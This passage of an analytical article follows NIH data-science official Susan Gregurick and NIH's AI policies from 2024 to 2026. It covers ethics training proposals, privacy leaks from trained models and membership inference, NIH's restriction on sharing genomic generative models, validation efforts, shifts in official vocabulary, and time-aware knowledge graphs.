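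The figures fit a plan for three new awards a year in each programme. With postdoctoral awards lasting five years and curriculum grants lasting three, there would be 15 postdoctoral awards by the fifth year and nine curriculum grants by the third. At full size the three programmes would cost $8.4 million a year, about 2% of the nearly $400 million that Gregurick later said NIH spent annually on AI-related research grants. Fifteen postdoctoral researchers could join only a small fraction of NIH's AI projects, so most of the effect would have to come from the teaching materials, which ODSS hoped to help other institutions reuse, including poorer ones.

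It is less clear how much ethics the biomedical students would learn. The proposals built on a 2022 training study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified five "ethics-first competencies": documenting datasets, using standard terms, cleaning data, curating and sharing data, and reusing data with the help of AI. All five can help prevent harm, but they are data management skills. A student could master them without considering whether patients had agreed to a use of their records, or whether anyone should build a particular model. The separate curriculum for bioethicists would have been a better place for those questions, if its graduates then joined research teams.

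Training also cannot remove every cause that researchers identified at the March meeting. They said that the incentive to clean and document data was often weak and that commercial competition encouraged developers to hurry. Participants suggested stronger measures, such as stricter review of data-sharing plans, peer review that considers ethics, and AI ethics experts on the boards that approve human research. The May proposals included none of these.

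The slides include a request for the council to vote on each programme, but not the result. Approval would not have guaranteed any money, and it is unclear whether NIH ever funded the three programmes.

### Gregurick's statements in late 2024

Gregurick discussed training again in a lecture at NIH's National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences on 29 October 2024. According to Environmental Factor's *Data science infrastructure fuels biomedical research* (2024), she said that "leaving a legacy is really leaving people in place to lead". She also argued that when people with different backgrounds and viewpoints work together, "the end result is so much better". This argument for diversity is more general than the one in the June slides, because it rests on the quality of the work rather than on preventing harm to particular groups.

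As Environmental Factor reported it, the lecture was mostly about computing and data. Gregurick said NIH was leading the effort to secure clinical data for the National AI Research Resource, a government project to give researchers data and computing power. A year earlier she had told GovCIO Media & Research that NIH's priority for the resource was to broaden participation, including by "enhancing trustworthy AI". The training she described in October consisted of data science fellowships and free access to more than 12,000 online courses. The article does not mention bias or the three ethics programmes proposed in May.

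On 18 December 2024 the ODSS website published a blog post called "Public Trust in Biomedical Research in the Era of Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Challenges".

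## 2025 to 2026: privacy leaks from models, validation and changed priorities

### How a model can reveal its training data

Gregurick's earlier statements on privacy concerned who could see or link patients' records. In 2025 she warned of leaks from trained models themselves, saying in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIH Advances AI Use with Agentic Tools to Boost Health Research* that as AI tools become more sophisticated, "they may increasingly run the risk of exposing the underlying ...".

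The same sentence appears in NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which asked the public on 30 May how to prevent such leaks. The Office of Science Policy, not ODSS, collected the replies. Gregurick's statement is therefore good evidence of NIH's position but weak evidence of her own thinking.

Generative models produce text, images or artificial genetic sequences. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. If a record is very unusual or appears many times in that data, the parameters may encode the record itself instead of a general pattern. Someone who enters the first part of the record may then get the rest back. The research NIH cited includes a 2023 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from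 language models in commercial use.

An attacker can also learn about a person without recovering a record. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's data, such as a genome from an ancestry website, and wants to know whether that person took part in a study. Models tend to fit the records they were trained on better than similar records that were not in the training data, so an unusually close fit suggests that the person took part. If everyone in the study had HIV, knowing that the person took part reveals their diagnosis.

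How much an attacker learns depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the study, and correctly flags 60 of those 100.

| Invented figures | False alarms: 5% | False alarms: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Participants flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Non-participants flagged | 495 | about 10 |
| Flagged people who were in the study | 11% | 86% |

The last row is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of tested people who were in the study, *t* is the share of participants the attack identifies, and *f* is the false alarm rate. Both attacks identify the same number of participants, but only the second gives the attacker good reason to believe the result. A genome leak is especially serious because people cannot change their genome as they could a password, and because it also contains information about their relatives.

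Gregurick said that researchers had developed several ways to protect privacy. A well-known one, differential privacy, adds random noise during training. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where developers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and an attacker learns almost nothing about whether someone took part. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is very weak.

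The noise may also work against Gregurick's aim of reducing bias. A small group has few records for a model to learn from, so noise that hides one person's contribution can easily hide the group's too. Stronger privacy could therefore make a model less accurate for patients whom medical AI already serves badly.

Some projects can avoid the problem by keeping patient records away from the AI. HealthTech reports that the AI that helps convert studies to a common format at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute works from public descriptions of the data. Diagnostic models can't be built this way because they must learn from patient data.

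### The restriction on genomic models

NIH restricted the sharing of some models while it looked for better solutions. Gregurick told GovCIO that researchers who train generative models on controlled-access genomic data may not share them, "including model parameters, except with collaborators". The rule comes from NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice of 28 March, and is stricter than her summary:

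- The collaborators must also have NIH's approval to use the data.
- Researchers may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project.
- Nobody may enter controlled-access data into a public generative AI tool, for instance in a prompt.

NIH classes these models and their parameters as "Data Derivatives". Approved users had already agreed not to pass on the data or anything derived from them, so the same agreement now covers the models. The rule is easy to apply because NIH does not have to show that a particular model leaks data. However, it treats a model trained with strong privacy protection the same as one that has memorised many of its training records. The notice also names only generative models, although membership inference can work on other kinds, such as those that predict disease risk.

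National security is another reason for caution. According to Falvella, NIH barred countries of concern from its controlled-access data in April 2025. The ban would achieve little if someone in those countries could download a model and extract the data from it.

NIH called the restriction a temporary pause, and comments closed on 16 July 2025. In March 2026, Boja (2026), a National Cancer Institute official, still presented the restriction as current in *Data Sharing in Digital Age*. Neither the proposed requirements nor the genomic policy changes in NIH's draft policy of December 2025 mention sharing trained models.

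### Testing a model that outsiders cannot have

The restriction conflicts with NIH's commitment to independent testing. *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), a plan NIH published in August under a presidential order, lists nine tenets, including transparency. The first is reproducibility, which NIH defines as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis by several methods and reach consistent results. Yet a scientist who doubts a published claim about a genomic model can obtain the model only by collaborating with the people who built it, which makes the scientist less independent of them.

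A sceptic with access to the same data could train a second model, but if it performed much worse, it would be hard to tell whether the original claim was wrong or the training had differed in some detail. The original model may no longer exist once the first project has closed.

The restriction limits the harm from an unchecked model, because hospitals without approval to use the data cannot adopt it. But their patients also miss any benefit from the model, and published findings based on it could still mislead other researchers.

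The notice does not stop developers from publishing a model card with accuracy figures for each group, as participants in the 2024 transparency workshop wanted, but readers would have to trust the figures. It would be better to let outsiders test the model without taking a copy. AMIA (2026), an association of health informatics specialists, urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. It also opposed rigid security standards that would burden institutions with few resources, some of which treat patients left out of research data.

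NIH already allows a similar arrangement for imputation, which compares a genome with a large reference collection to fill in parts that a test did not measure. Researchers upload genetic data to a secure server, which encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days. They never receive the reference genomes. In its December draft, NIH asked for views on letting approved users run such servers, provided that the servers are protected against known attacks, meet NIH's security standards and are funded or operated by a federal agency.

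A comparable server for AI models would let outsiders try a model on their own patients. Leaks would still be a risk, because some membership inference attacks need only the model's outputs. The operator would have to watch for suspicious queries and perhaps limit each user's total number of queries.

### Validation and NIH's first AI strategy

Gregurick also told GovCIO about plans for NIH's first AI strategy. According to the reporter, it would cover high-impact uses of AI, AI in the agency's own operations, best practices for validating AI in health care, and work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to evaluate clinical tools. The work with the FDA could matter most, because NIH has no authority to regulate clinical products.

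Gregurick said the strategy would "enhance transparency" and "foster synergy across programs". Fierce Healthcare's *NIH seeks comment on creation of first AI strategic plan* reported that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had used similar language to describe a central structure to connect separate NIH programmes. "Transparency" may therefore have meant clarity about the agency's work rather than disclosure of how a model was built.

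Gil Alterovitz, who had headed the Department of Veterans Affairs' AI institute, led the public consultation on the strategy, rather than Gregurick, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VHA's AI Chief Led NIH's New AI RFI*. The article also explains that "high-impact" is a federal category for AI that may put people's rights or safety at risk, so a strategy that concentrated on such uses might be more cautious than the phrase suggests.

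Memoli promised a one-year action plan and a longer-term plan, but it is unclear whether NIH has published either. In December 2025, HHS, NIH's parent department, issued a separate AI strategy covering research, health care and public health. In it, HHS promised to reduce bureaucracy and said it had made ChatGPT available to all its staff.

GovCIO's article also includes a small example of validation at NIH, involving GeneAgent, a National Library of Medicine tool that describes what a set of genes does. Zhiyong Lu, a senior investigator at the library, said the tool then compares each prediction with databases that experts maintain, and reports whether they support or refute it. This should catch many invented claims, but it will miss errors already in the databases and may find no support for a discovery that is correct but new.

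### The assurance pilot

NIH has also looked at what researchers need in order to test their own models. AI assurance means gathering evidence that a system works as intended and that its risks are acceptable. NIH worked with MITRE, which operates a federally funded health research centre, to run pilots on real research projects. The resulting report, *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026), also had contributors from universities, a national laboratory and a hospital.

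In a summary on the ODSS website, NIH (2026) reported that researchers lacked clear, standard guidance, had no consistent way to align their work with ethical and technical standards, relied on inefficient tools they had built themselves, and could not sustain the effort of maintaining AI systems on a larger scale. This fits what ODSS grant-holders had said in March 2024. The summary describes obstacles developers face but gives no error rates or comparisons between groups of patients.

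NIH and MITRE recommended a permanent laboratory, called CORAL, to produce playbooks, benchmarks and testing methods. Shared benchmarks could spare small teams a lot of work and make their results easier to compare. As NIH describes it, the lab would supply advice and tools but would not approve or reject models. One of its stated aims is to speed up the adoption of AI. Good testing can do that by showing a model is safe, but it protects patients only if a bad result can also stop a project.

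Some officials wanted to slow adoption at the agency. In Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026), an official named Weber described the work needed to introduce AI tools properly and said it was hard because "people want to sprint".

### Changes in official vocabulary

By 2026, much of the earlier language about equity had disappeared from descriptions of these programmes, most clearly in the case of AIM-AHEAD. In lecture slides, Gregurick (2022) gave its full name, which ends "to Advance Health Equity and Researcher Diversity". Around the end of 2023, she still described its partnerships as a way to bring in under-represented groups. By April 2026, NIH referred only to "researchers and communities across the United States".

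The wording of the 2025–2030 Strategic Plan for Data Science changed less. In the opening letter, quoted in AIwire's *NIH Highlights AI and Advanced Computing in New Data Science Strategic Plan* (2025), Monica Bertagnolli looks forward to "better health to all people" and to contributions from "the broadest research community possible". This is close to the "data that includes everyone" in Gregurick's 2024 slides. However, Bertagnolli was no longer NIH's director when the plan came out in June 2025. NIH had drafted an earlier version for 2023 to 2028, so some of the work predates the change of government.

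| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who should benefit | "rapidly and equitably adopted" (2024 slides) | "better health to all people" (2025 plan) |
| AIM-AHEAD | "Health Equity and Researcher Diversity" (2022 slides) | "across the United States" (April 2026 web page) |
| Trust | "trustable" AI that "reduces bias and risks" (2024 slides) | "accurate, context-aware, and trustworthy insights" (November 2026 post) |
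| The technology | AI | Super Intelligence, or SI (since September 2026) |

The titles of the posts listed under Gregurick's biography are less helpful. Two from August and September 2025 celebrate AIM-AHEAD's innovations and training, using only its short name. NIH's list includes posts for Women's History Month and Hispanic Heritage Month in 2023, but none for such months since. These posts therefore stopped more than a year before the Trump administration took office in January 2025, and politics may have had nothing to do with it.

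The term "SI" simply reflects the executive order of 29 September 2026. On 7 October NIH announced an effort to build "SI-ready data", and Gregurick's post of 6 November uses SI throughout. But the ODSS notice for a seminar on 13 November still refers to AI-ready data, and Bridge2AI has kept its name.

These changes do not show that Gregurick changed her mind. An official who writes for an agency has to use its vocabulary, and the administration was also reviewing the programmes' vocabulary. In October 2026, a notice on Bridge2AI's *Press Releases & Announcements* said that the site was under review "in compliance with Administration directives". The site's menu still had a section on ethics. The November post is also about a technical competition, so it proves little that the post doesn't mention "equity" or "bias".

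In August 2026, NIH's AI policy page still contained a promise of partnerships that "drive transparency, privacy, and equity". It also listed President Biden's executive order on trustworthy AI as a resource, although President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025. This material may have remained only because NIH had not updated the page.

Even so, the wording can affect what NIH funds. In a statement first published in August 2025, NIH (2025) committed to research that "promises the greatest benefit to the public". A model that helps most patients a little might meet that standard better than one that corrects a serious failure in a small group. An explicit goal of equity gives reviewers a reason to support the second model.

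### Facts that change over time

In her November post on the NIH website, Gregurick linked trustworthiness to knowing when facts were true. The post discussed knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "drug A treats disease B". Most biomedical knowledge graphs do not record when a fact was true, so an AI system that draws on one may recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

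The system may also combine facts that do not belong together. Suppose a patient took drug A in 2015 and drug B in 2025, and the two drugs are dangerous when combined. Without the dates, the system could flag the patient as having been at risk, although the patient never took both at once.

Gregurick also distinguished between when something happened and when anyone could have known about it. For example, a hospital might take a patient's blood on Monday, a doctor might choose a treatment on Tuesday, and the laboratory might report an infection on Wednesday. If the graph stores only Monday, the date the patient already had the infection, a system reviewing Tuesday's decision will treat the infection as known to the doctor. A model tested on such records will also seem better at early diagnosis than it could be on a real ward, where the result has not yet arrived.

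One solution is to store with each fact both the period in which it was true and the moment it became available. To reconstruct a decision made at time *t*, the system would use only facts available by *t* and check that they were true for the period in question. This could also matter for bias, though Gregurick did not make the connection. If one group of patients waits longer for test results, ignoring the delay will distort that group's records more.

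The ODSS competition about time offers $1 million in prizes for methods of this kind. In the first phase, up to ten entrants can win $25,000 each for a design and a specific medical use. Only those winners can then build a prototype and compete for prizes of $350,000, $250,000 and $150,000. They must test it on realistic data or scenarios, show that it improves on a graph without dates, and explain how others could adapt it.

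The second phase should reveal which designs work in theory but not in practice. But entrants choose their own medical problem, so the judges may have to compare a system that tracks treatment guidelines with one that follows patients through a hospital. The winning methods will also depend on the dates in existing records, and a hospital that never recorded when a test result reached the doctor cannot easily recover that information.
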